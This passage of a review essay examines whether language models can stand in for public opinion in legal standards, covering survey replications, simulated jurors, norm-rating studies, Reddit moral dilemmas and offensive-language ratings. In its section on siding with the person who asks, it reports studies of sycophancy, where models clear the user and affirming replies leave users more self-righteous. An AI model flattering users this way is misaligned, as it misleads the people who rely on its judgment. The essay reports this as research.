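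In the third replication, a consumer discovers a $2.99 fee on every payment. The seller had promised, orally and in a flyer, that there were no fees, but the fine print allows them. Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers had asked laypeople and legally trained people how much the consumer consented to the fee, how fair it was and how likely a court was to enforce it. All eight models rated enforcement highest, consent second and fairness lowest. Both human groups had given the same order, so the result does not show which group the models resemble.

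The models' distance from the two groups is more informative but inconclusive. Five of the eight models were closer to the laypeople, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the legally trained group. If each model were equally likely to be closer to either group, five or more would be closer to the laypeople 36% of the time. Personas moved six of the eight models toward the lay answers, by about 0.3 points on each question. Arbel also reports that 23 of the 24 model averages fell within one standard deviation of the lay average. This is a lenient test because a standard deviation on a seven-point scale is often well over a point.

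The best model also changed with the topic. Mistral Medium was closest to people in the negligence experiment, but Grok-4-Fast was closest in the consent experiment, and in the fee experiment Mistral Medium's answers were on the lawyers' side. Someone with a new legal question would not know in advance which model to trust. Arbel concludes that models are better at showing which factors tend to matter to people than how much they matter. His data support this, although in the negligence experiment the models' answers also depended on cost, while people's answers showed no clear sign of doing so.

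In other repeated experiments, models have responded less like people. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 U.S. federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the appeal differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, roughly the opposite of the judges. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared models' and people's answers to questions about the ordinary meaning of legal language and found at best a moderate correlation.

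### Twenty-five reasonable quantities

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared models' answers directly with people's, rather than comparing how answers shifted between experimental conditions. They took 13 questions from Tobia's survey, such as how many weeks a buyer should have to return a product, and wrote 12 new ones. They recruited 500 people online and asked about half for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount. They then asked 26 models from six developers for the reasonable amount, 20 times each, for up to 520 model answers per question.

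The researchers ran three statistical tests on each question and corrected for the number of questions. The Brown–Forsythe test compares the spread of two sets of answers, and it showed a significant difference on 20 of the 25 questions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative shares of answers, and it showed a difference on 23. The Brunner–Munzel test measures how often a randomly chosen model answer exceeds a randomly chosen human one, and it showed that one group's answers tended to be higher than the other's on 19. The only two questions with no significant difference on any test were how many weeks a building project may run late and how many inappropriate comments a coworker may make before someone reports them.

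The models' answers usually varied less than people's. Patel and colleagues report the typical distance from the median for 22 of the questions, and it was smaller for the models on 13, equal on four and larger on five. On some questions the models nearly always gave the same answer, such as 24 hours for a landlord's notice before entering an apartment or $50 for a permit to demonstrate in a park, which the researchers described as treating a standard like a rule.

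They also found that the models favored the government and companies on several questions:

| Median reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
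| Likelihood that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Length of an employee's non-compete restriction | 6 months | 12 months |

The models' answers favored the government fairly consistently, and they also allowed longer GPS tracking without a warrant than people's answers did. The main exception is the demonstration permit, for which the models' price was lower than people's. The evidence about companies is more mixed. The models' answers allowed fewer data breaches per year than people's did, and smaller cost overruns in a building contract. The pollution question is also hard to interpret, because a lower figure could mean either more trust in the company or a stricter view of what is acceptable.

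Some of the tilt may come from memorized law. Patel and colleagues think the answers are unlikely to be in the models' training data, but the law sets a number for some of the questions. California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord, and federal immigration law gives the government 90 days to remove a person after a final order. A model that answers "90 days" may be recalling that period, while most survey participants have probably never heard of it. If so, recalling the law makes the model's answer a less accurate estimate of lay opinion, and the answer reveals little about whether the model favors the government.

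Memorized survey results seem less important. The average Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is 0.36 on the 13 questions Tobia had already published and 0.38 on the 12 new ones. If the models had memorized Tobia's results, they should have done noticeably better on his questions.

### How good the match is

Despite these differences, Patel and colleagues conclude that the models do "fairly well". They point out that the legal standard is vague, that most of the differences are moderate, and that the typical answers and the shapes of the distributions look similar when plotted. In their view, no model mean or median was wildly different from the human one.

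The models' answers differed significantly from people's in 23 of 25 comparisons, which sounds worse than it is. Significance shows that a difference exists but gives little indication of its size. With about 230 people and 500 model answers on a question, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect a gap of roughly 15 percentage points between the cumulative shares. The gap reached 50 points on only four questions.

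The claim about wildly different medians is harder to accept. Ninety days of detention is nine times ten days, and a random model answer exceeded a random human answer 94% of the time, both on that question and on the hourly fee a charity should pay its lawyers. Even small gaps can change the outcome of a case. If the median answer were the legal limit, a 14-minute traffic stop would be too long under the human median but acceptable under the model median.

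The study also lacks a baseline for how hard the task is, such as the average error of a single person or of a lawyer guessing what the public thinks. Each question states its unit, so any model with rough information about how long traffic stops and building delays last will give an answer of the right order of magnitude. Without a baseline, "fairly well" overstates the models' agreement with the human panel, though it seems a fair description of their ability to avoid absurd answers.

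The demographic results are weaker still. Patel and colleagues represented each group's answers to all 25 questions as a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were to the models'. The models were closer to men than to women, to white than to nonwhite participants, to people aged 45 and over than to younger ones, and to people with a bachelor's degree than to those with less education. The differences ranged from a Cohen's *d* (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.10 for gender to 0.25 for education. At 0.25, a randomly drawn set of answers from people with a bachelor's degree would be closer to the models than one from people with less education about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

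All four gaps were statistically significant, but the researchers calculated significance from thousands of simulated draws from the same survey. Drawing more samples can make such a test significant without adding any participants. Only three of the 25 questions showed a significant difference between human groups. The gaps, which Patel and colleagues call preliminary, may be real, but so far they are too small to explain much of the disagreement between the models and people.

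### What repeated runs are a sample of

Both studies treat model runs somewhat like survey participants, and the statistics depend on whether that is justified. Asking 100 randomly chosen Californians a question samples what Californians think, while asking one model the same question 100 times samples what that model produces for that prompt and those settings. More runs give a more precise estimate of the model's average answer but add no information about Californians.

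Arbel's *p*-value for the effect of custom in the models is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰¹, so it is practically certain that these models respond to custom. The evidence on whether they respond as people do is limited by the size of Jaeger's experiment, which had 99 people, and running more model sessions would not change that.

Nor are 520 answers from 26 models the same as 520 independent answers. Survey statisticians face this problem when they interview several members of the same household, and they use a formula for the effective sample size:

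effective size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of answers, *m* is the number from each model, and ρ measures how alike the answers from the same model are. If ρ is 0, the effective size is the full 520. If each model always repeats itself while different models disagree, ρ is 1 and the effective size is 26. With ρ at 0.8, it is 32. Even this may be too high, because the models come from only six developers, who train on overlapping text. Arbel calculates that seven of eight models would agree with people by chance only 3.5% of the time, but this has the same problem because it treats the models as independent coin tosses.

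Researchers also partly control the spread of the answers. Patel and colleagues set the temperature, which determines how random a model's output is, to 1. A lower setting would usually have made each model's answers more uniform, and a higher one more varied. Patel and colleagues also pooled the answers from all the models, which makes the spread harder to interpret. The models' typical distance from the median was 60 days on the detention question, compared with 8 days for people, but that could mean either that each model's answers varied widely or that each model answered consistently but differently from the others. A person who asked one chatbot the question several times would get varied answers in the first case and similar answers in the second.

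Giving a model personas doesn't turn its runs into a sample of the public either. Arbel drew his personas for the fee experiment from a nationally representative pool, so the mix of ages and incomes is realistic, but the answers are still the model's estimates of what such people think. Those estimates may be accurate, but the only way to find out is to compare them with the answers of real people who fit the same descriptions.

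Finally, a sample of runs shows only how a model answered at a particular time. Harvard Law School reports that Carissa Chen put 100 questions about interpreting historical legal texts to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries, and found that the answers were inconsistent over time. A court that relied on last year's runs might not be able to reproduce them.

### Simulated jurors

Companies already sell simulated juries to trial lawyers, but a study with human mock jurors suggests that buyers should be careful. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) first asked models to invent realistic panels of federal jurors. One model produced a 102-year-old who worked as both a marine biologist and a DJ. Another produced Michael Scott, a paper company manager from Scranton, Pennsylvania, who is the main character of the television comedy *The Office*.

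The researchers then recruited about 1,200 people eligible for jury service. Each read about a robbery trial in which one defendant, George, had confessed. In one version the confession named his codefendant, William. In others it implicated William only indirectly, replaced his name with a blank, or called him "the other person". Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made them to find William guilty. Harrington and Stillwell gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 the same task and included each participant's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education. Stillwell's paper on the human results dates from July 2025, after these models were released, so memorized findings are unlikely to have helped them.

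| | Average error | Average error, counting direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

Harrington and Stillwell compare the first column with a human figure of 2.03 and conclude that all three models perform worse than people. This comparison is unfair to the models because 2.03 is how far the participants were from their own average, which is the error of someone who already knows that average and always guesses it. A perfect imitation of a juror would vary as much as jurors do, so it would score worse. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen participants would differ by about 2.9 points. Compared with using one participant's rating to predict another's, GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate, Gemini was about as accurate, and Claude was clearly less accurate.

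The results for each wording are worse for Claude. When the confession contained a blank or "the other person", people's average ratings ranged from 5.8 to 6.8 across education levels, while Claude's ranged from 1.7 to 2.0. When the confession named William or implicated him indirectly, Claude's averages were between 5.2 and 5.9, close to the human ones. People evidently worked out that "the other person" was William and held the confession against him, whereas Claude stressed in its written explanations that the statement did not identify him.

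This difference bears on a defendant's constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. William cannot cross-examine George if George does not testify. In *Samia v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use a codefendant's confession that referred to the defendant as "the other person", provided the judge told jurors to consider it only against the codefendant who confessed. A lawyer who tested such a confession on Claude would conclude that removing the name protects the defendant, but the human data suggest that it makes little difference.

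GPT-4.1's small average error is also misleading. When the confession named William, the model gave a rating of exactly 9 to all 46 simulated Black jurors, all 33 with only a high school diploma and all 64 with incomes between $50,000 and $74,999. Harrington and Stillwell see this as evidence that the model treats identity as a script. A simpler explanation is that it gave nearly everyone a 9, whatever their identity. Either way, it did not reproduce the disagreement among real participants, whose ratings typically had a standard deviation of more than two points. People's ratings of the two clearer wordings averaged about 6, so GPT-4.1 probably rated the named confession too high and others too low, and the errors canceled out.

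The researchers also trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on their participants' answers and report much smaller errors. But they had not yet set aside a separate group of participants to test it on, and a model can do well on answers it has already seen without being able to predict new ones.

In a much larger simulation, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), Cho-Ying Wu, a researcher at Bosch, used GPT-5.4 to write 500 controversial criminal cases, along with the defendants, their statements to the court and the jurors' profiles. A practicing lawyer reviewed the cases and statements. Twenty models then played the jurors and made 432,000 decisions, some with the defendant's statement and some without it.

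The statement left the severity of the verdict unchanged in roughly 70% to 85% of decisions, depending on the model. For 15 of the 20 models, it made verdicts harsher on average. Wu points out that this resembles research on human jurors, who often make up their minds early and may hear remorse as an admission of guilt. But some of the changes could be random. For GPT-5.4, the statement led to a milder verdict in 8.3% of decisions and a harsher one in 8.8%, about what one would expect if the statement had no effect and the model's answers varied at random between two verdicts. Having the models decide the same case twice without a statement would have shown how often their verdicts change by chance.

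Wu also found that simulated conservative jurors gave harsher verdicts than simulated liberal ones, and that simulated jurors were more lenient toward defendants whose backgrounds matched their own politics. Some research on human jurors suggests the same. However, each profile gave the juror's politics as a number from −5 to +5, so the models may have been reproducing a stereotype. Wu mainly compared the results with published findings, not with verdicts from people who judged the same cases. In the robbery study, where people judged the same case as the models, Republicans and Democrats differed by less than half a point on the ten-point scale. A lawyer who used simulated verdicts to choose jurors by their politics could be relying on a difference that is much smaller among real jurors.

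## Ratings of everyday behavior as acceptable or unacceptable

Suppose a man talks loudly on the phone on a bus. A language model can estimate how acceptable most people would find the call, give its own verdict, or advise the man when he asks whether he did anything wrong. Models perform very differently on these three tasks, though studies often treat performance on one as evidence about the others. Models predict average American ratings of everyday behavior very accurately. Their own verdicts match people's less well and depend heavily on how the question is worded. When giving advice, many models tend to side with the person asking.

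### Predicting average American ratings

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviors, such as eating, flirting and cursing, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers later asked GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average rating of each scenario to two decimal places, and averaged its answers.

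GPT-4.5's estimates had an R² of 0.89, which means that they accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings. They were off by 0.68 points on average. The researchers then calculated how far each participant's own ratings were from the averages, and GPT-4.5 was closer than all 555 people. Three newer models did nearly as well:

| | Average error (points) | People beaten | People beaten, estimates rounded |
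|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column gives the fairer comparison, because participants could only choose whole numbers. GPT-5 had the highest R², at 0.91, but a larger average error than GPT-4.5. It was better than GPT-4.5 at predicting which scenarios people rate higher, but worse at predicting the exact ratings.

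The models also made similar mistakes, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. All four rated kissing at the movies 1.5 to 3 points more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there 2 to 3 points less acceptable. Three of the four rated reading in church far too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants thought of hymns and scripture, while the models' estimates fit someone reading for their own purposes. A second model is a weak check on the first if both are likely to be wrong about the same scenarios.

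### Why a good estimate of the average beats most people

Beating 555 people sounds like a deep understanding of social norms, but it is easier than it seems. Here are invented ratings from four people, along with a model's estimates of their average:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Average | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call on a bus | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Eating in class | 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
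| Singing in a park | 8 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| *Mean distance from average* | *1.7* | *1.7* | *2.0* | *2.0* | | *1.0* |

The model's ratings are off by a full point every time, yet overall they are closer to the group average than any person's ratings. Each person disagrees with the group about something, and these disagreements cancel out in the average but count in full toward that person's error.

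If all four people had agreed, rating the phone call 5, eating in class 4 and singing 7, the averages and the model's errors would be the same, but the model would beat nobody. So the share of people a model beats depends on how much people disagree as well as on how accurate the model is. The score also doesn't measure whether the model can predict that people disagree about phone calls, since its estimate of 6 would have the same error whether or not they did.

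People disagreed considerably in the real data. The reported standard errors imply that ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a typical person was probably about 1.6 points from the average. A model with an error below 1 point would probably beat nearly everyone. The R² of 0.89 is better evidence of skill because it doesn't depend on how far individuals are from the average.

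The people and the models were also doing different tasks. Participants gave their own ratings, while the models estimated the average. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared norm. This is only partly convincing, since someone may dislike eating in class and know that most people mind it less. A follow-up by the same team, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removed the problem by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person.

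The follow-up also found that people's errors differed from person to person, so averaging many people's estimates greatly improved accuracy. Averaging several models' estimates helped little because the models shared their errors. Combining people's estimates with models' estimates worked best. A court that wanted to know the average view might therefore gain more by adding some people's estimates to a model's than by adding more models.

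Models' ability to estimate disagreement needs a separate test. For *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 144 moral scenarios from 727 Americans who matched the national population in age, gender and ethnicity. Four models' ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.93 to 0.97, and at 0.89 to 0.95 on the half of the scenarios the researchers had newly written, so memorized answers explain little of the success. The researchers then compared methods of recovering the full spread of ratings. Asking a model for its rating 500 times was among the worst methods. Asking how much people's ratings would vary, or what share of people would choose each rating, generally worked better.

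This changes how to interpret the earlier finding that models' repeated answers about reasonable quantities vary less than people's. A model that nearly always answers "24 hours" may still be able to estimate, when asked, how many people would say 12 or 48.

### Verdicts on Reddit's dilemmas

Much of the evidence on models' own verdicts comes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters can blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The official verdict comes from the comment with the most upvotes minus downvotes.

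Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave 10,826 of these posts to seven models that are now old. GPT-4 agreed most closely with the forum, but its Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34. Although GPT-4 and the forum cleared similar shares of posters (75% and 76%), they often disagreed about which ones to clear.

The models agreed even less with one another. Claude Haiku cleared 87% of posters, while Llama 2 cleared 1% and blamed 79%. In one post, a woman refused to go into a store to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety. The top comment harshly blamed the woman because a pregnancy was at stake. Claude Haiku praised her for helping her sister become more independent, and GPT-4 blamed nobody. Still, when more of the seven models agreed on a verdict, a larger share of commenters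 usually chose it too.

A single official verdict doesn't show how divided the commenters were. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models with the full split of opinion on 1,618 dilemmas from the second half of 2024. They asked each model about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgments of it, then compared the shares of "acceptable" answers. If 60% of commenters found the conduct acceptable and a model answered "acceptable" on 90% of runs, the gap was 30 percentage points.

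The average gap was 25 points for the best GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. Pooling different models' answers reduced it to 22, but personas based on commenters' age and gender didn't help. The models did well when nearly all commenters agreed. When commenters split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 34 points for the GPT models, which often gave the same answer nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

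Part of this pattern follows from how the gap is calculated. A model that always gave the majority verdict would have a gap of at most 10 points when nine in ten commenters agreed, and of nearly 50 when they split evenly. The result shows that repeated runs don't reflect the disagreement among commenters in the cases where someone seeking advice most needs to know about it, but it doesn't show that models misjudge the majority more often in hard cases.

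The wording of the question also affects models' verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 posts from early 2025 and gave them to four models. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the same question would. Retelling the story from a different point of view, without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3%. Changing the instructions had a larger effect. On a smaller set of cases, structured formats that differed in details such as whether the explanation came before the verdict produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. But that set contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, whereas forum users clear most posters, so verdicts on ordinary posts are probably more stable than this figure suggests.

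It is also unclear whom the forum represents. Its more than 22 million subscribers chose to join, and Russo and colleagues found explicit demographic information for only a limited subset of commenters. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, think the human answers in their data, many of them from Reddit, probably reflect American norms. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) warns that votes depend on earlier votes, so a comment may win because it was popular early. Commenters also hear only the poster's side. A model that matched the forum perfectly would agree with its most active users, who are not a jury pool or the local community that *Miller* requires.

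### Siding with the person who asks

The posters on the forum are involved in the conflicts they describe, as users often are when they ask a chatbot for advice. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts for which the forum's verdict was that the poster was at fault. On average, the models rated the poster as not at fault in 51% of these posts.

This figure probably overstates favoritism. The researchers chose only posts where the forum blamed the poster, so every disagreement with the forum counted as siding with the user. A model that didn't favor users would also clear some of these posters, by mistake or because the forum was too harsh.

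A better test presents the same conflict from both sides. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) paired each of 1,000 posts in which the forum had cleared the poster with a version told by the other party. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. Researchers usually test models through a programming interface, but most of the public uses the companies' chat apps, so Klem and Peters tested both. The table shows how often each model cleared both parties.

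| | Programming interface | Chat app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models found neither party at fault about twice as often in the app as through the programming interface, and DeepSeek did so about half as often. The differences recurred when Klem and Peters repeated the app test three times, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but they could not determine the cause. A study that uses only the programming interface may therefore poorly reflect the answers the public gets.

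A model can clear both parties without favoritism. The models had to answer that the writer was or was not at fault, with no option to say that nobody was, so a model that blamed neither the teenager nor the mother would have to clear both. But this can't easily explain why the same model cleared both parties so much more often in one setting than in the other.

How far models side with users also varies with how the users write and whom they mention. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the models often blamed the writer more, so they were not simply agreeing with the writer. *SyPS* (2026) finds that cues such as confidence or distress change how far models side with a user, so a test with one neutral wording may understate the problem. *ELEPHANT* (2025) finds that when the forum had blamed the poster, models were more likely to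 miss the fault if the post mentioned a husband or boyfriend, and more likely to recognize it if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend.

These verdicts can influence the people who receive them. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up either to affirm them or not to. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better. A litigant who asks a chatbot whether he acted reasonably may come away more confident than he should be, even if the model could accurately predict what a jury would think.

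### Other countries and languages

The best results so far are for predictions of American opinion. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tests predictions elsewhere. It uses a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). The survey covered 150 scenarios, made by placing 15 behaviors in 10 situations. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

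A model can misjudge differences between societies in two ways. Suppose three countries' average ratings of a behavior are −1, 0 and 1. A model that estimates −0.5, 0 and 0.5 ranks the countries correctly but understates the differences between them. A model that estimates 0, 1 and −1 gets the spread of ratings right but assigns the ratings to the wrong countries.

The four models made both kinds of error. On average, their estimates varied between societies 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised this to between 0.26 and 0.40, which is still weak.

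The models were much better at telling which societies accept kissing and flirting than which accept talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more explicitly about cultural differences over behavior that some find vulgar. Errors were larger for less developed countries, but most of that pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied across scenarios.

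The survey's participants averaged 28 years old and about 70% were students, so it doesn't represent whole populations. But asking GPT-5 specifically about university students hardly improved its estimates, and the survey's data on values correlated fairly well with nationally representative surveys (0.73 to 0.85 across countries). Sampling problems probably explain some, but not most, of the mismatch.

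Dillion and colleagues had nationally representative data from 32 countries, but it covered attitudes to family life, not everyday manners. GPT-4.1's estimates of the national averages correlated with the actual averages at 0.60, and Llama 3.3's at 0.50. Both are well below the correlations of 0.93 or more for American moral scenarios, but the questions and models also differed, so nationality may not explain the whole gap. GPT-4.1 was most accurate for the United States and least accurate for Japan, Greece and France. Llama 3.3 was most accurate for India.

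When Eriksson and colleagues asked the models in the local language for 16 societies, the correlations rose modestly, by 0.04 to 0.12. The models' estimates also varied more between societies, but still less than the survey averages did. Whether asked in English or Arabic, no model gave estimates that reflected the difference in norms between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where the survey had used the same Arabic questionnaire.

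When the researchers named no country, the models' ratings resembled the ones they gave for the United States, which was the closest match of all 90 societies for three models and the second closest for the fourth. These default ratings did not match the survey's actual American averages especially well, so they were closer to the models' estimates of American opinion than to what Americans reported. A judge in Algiers who asked in English how people view some conduct, without saying which people, would probably get an answer based on those estimates.

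Naming the country improves models' answers, especially for countries far from this default. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined the internal workings of three open models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, for 75 countries. The more a country's name changed a model's internal state, the more it improved the model's answers, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. But even when given the country's name, the models in the 90-society study explained less than half of the variation.

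Telling the model the relevant norm helps more. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) re-examined a test of etiquette around the world. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.92 when given the specific rule of etiquette and 0.64 when given only the country. Another small model, Mistral-7B, scored 0.85 and 0.52, respectively. Both models were much better at applying a norm they were given than at working it out themselves, which is the harder part of applying a community standard.

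Models that classify norms correctly can still miss mistakes about them when answering users. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, gave 21 models 3,323 norms and asked whether each was universal, like the ban on torture, or specific to a culture, like the rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. Six models were right more than 97% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to assess, as they would for a user, statements containing a mistake about a norm, such as attributing it to a neighboring country. The same six models accepted the mistake, or replaced it with another, in 40% to 42% of cases.

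Liang and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge of norms is disconnected from their behavior. But their two tasks test different knowledge. A model can recognize that the chopstick rule belongs to some culture without knowing which of two neighboring countries follows it. Some of the bad answers may therefore reflect ignorance of the country's norms rather than a failure to use what the model knows. Such ignorance would fit the results from the 90 societies.

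## Ratings of offensive language and disagreement between groups

An average rating is a poor guide to whether a remark is offensive if the people it is about see it differently from everyone else. Researchers can check for this only if they record who gave each rating, and until recently few did. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) cites a review of 63 collections of offensive-language ratings, only 12 of which reported detailed information about the raters.

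Three newer collections do record it. Pei and Jurgens built POPQUORN from Reddit comments. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked people whether a chatbot's replies were safe in conversations where someone had tried to provoke it. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had people around the world rate English-language comments.

| | Items | Raters | Ratings per item |
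|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN (offensiveness part) | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262 in the United States | about 9 |
| DICES-350 | 350 chatbot conversations | 104 in the United States | 104 |
| D3CODE | 4,554 social media comments | 4,309 in 21 countries | at least 24 |

Agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29 in POPQUORN and values of 0.09 to 0.14 on a similar measure among people from the same region in D3CODE. These figures overstate disagreement about ordinary comments, because both teams deliberately chose many borderline ones. But borderline comments are the ones to which a community-standards test is hard to apply.

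### Differences between groups and between individuals

In POPQUORN, Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive than White raters did on a five-point scale. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings about 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Pei and Jurgens found no significant difference between men and women or between levels of education. Their statistical test accounted for differences between comments but not between individual raters. Each person rated about 50 comments, so a few unusually strict raters could have made a group difference look more certain than it is.

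*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) reports a different pattern. Men rated chatbot answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 28% more sensitive than liberals did. Sex may matter more for ratings of chatbot answers than for ratings of Reddit comments, or the samples may have differed.

Even the clearer group differences are small compared with those between individuals. If ratings of a typical comment have a standard deviation of about one point, a randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen White rater about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Country also makes little difference to how much raters agree. In D3CODE, agreement between people from different regions was 0.09 to 0.11, only slightly below the agreement within most regions.

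Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this more directly by training a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to predict individual people's ratings. Including each rater's age, gender, race and education in the input improved its predictions somewhat. Using an identification number for each rater instead, so that the model could learn that person's habits, improved them much more, and adding the demographic details to the number made no substantial difference. The demographic details hardly helped the model predict ratings by people who were not in its training data. Most of the earlier improvement came from raters with a unique combination of characteristics, which had identified them individually.

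Small samples can also make group differences look larger than they are. Davani and colleagues list comments on which the eight regions split four to four. One asks whether God's law changes because more Americans support abortion and same-sex marriage. Most raters found it offensive in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian region, but not in Western Europe, Oceania, East Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. A region might have only three raters for a comment, though, so one person could decide its majority. If every rater had tossed a coin, the regions would have split four to four on 27% of comments. The example shows how much a label can depend on who happens to give it, but it is weak evidence that Western Europeans and North Americans have different standards.

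### What a majority vote discards

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compare men's and women's ratings of one comment from POPQUORN. The commenter uses a swear word, calls some restrictive laws both funny and sad, and wants old "pseudo-religious" men to stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated the comment from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The researchers also had a model, Llama 70B, rate it with no further information, then as a man, and then as a woman.

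| Share giving each rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Llama, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 3.5 |
| Llama, told to answer as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 2.5 |
| Llama, told to answer as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 1.2 |

The men and the women have the same mean, but the men all chose the middle of the scale or just below it, while two women saw nothing offensive and one gave the highest rating. The most common answer among all eight raters is 3, so a dataset that keeps only that answer would record the comment as moderately offensive, although five of the eight disagreed. (Eight people are far too few to show how men and women in general would rate it.)

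A majority vote also discards the margin, so a comment that five of nine raters find offensive gets the same label as one that all nine do. It can discard a whole group's view too. POPQUORN's raters roughly match the American population, so about one of the nine or so ratings on a typical comment comes from a Black rater. Even if all Black Americans found a comment offensive, their ratings could seldom change its label. A representative panel doesn't solve this problem, because a minority group's raters are still outnumbered on it.

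In DICES, the company's safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of conversations. The experts called 30% of all conversations unsafe when most raters called them safe, and did the reverse for only 4%. The experts may well be right when the company is enforcing its own policy, but the raters' answers are better evidence of what a community accepts, so a model trained on the expert labels would be too strict for a community-standards test.

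### Predicting each rater and choosing a jury

A model can preserve disagreement between raters by predicting each rater's answer separately and combining the answers only at the end. Gordon and colleagues (2022) built such a system for toxic comments in *Jury Learning*. The user chooses the makeup of a jury, for example how many women or how many Black people it includes. The system then fills the seats with raters from its dataset, predicts each rater's answer and combines the predictions into a verdict.

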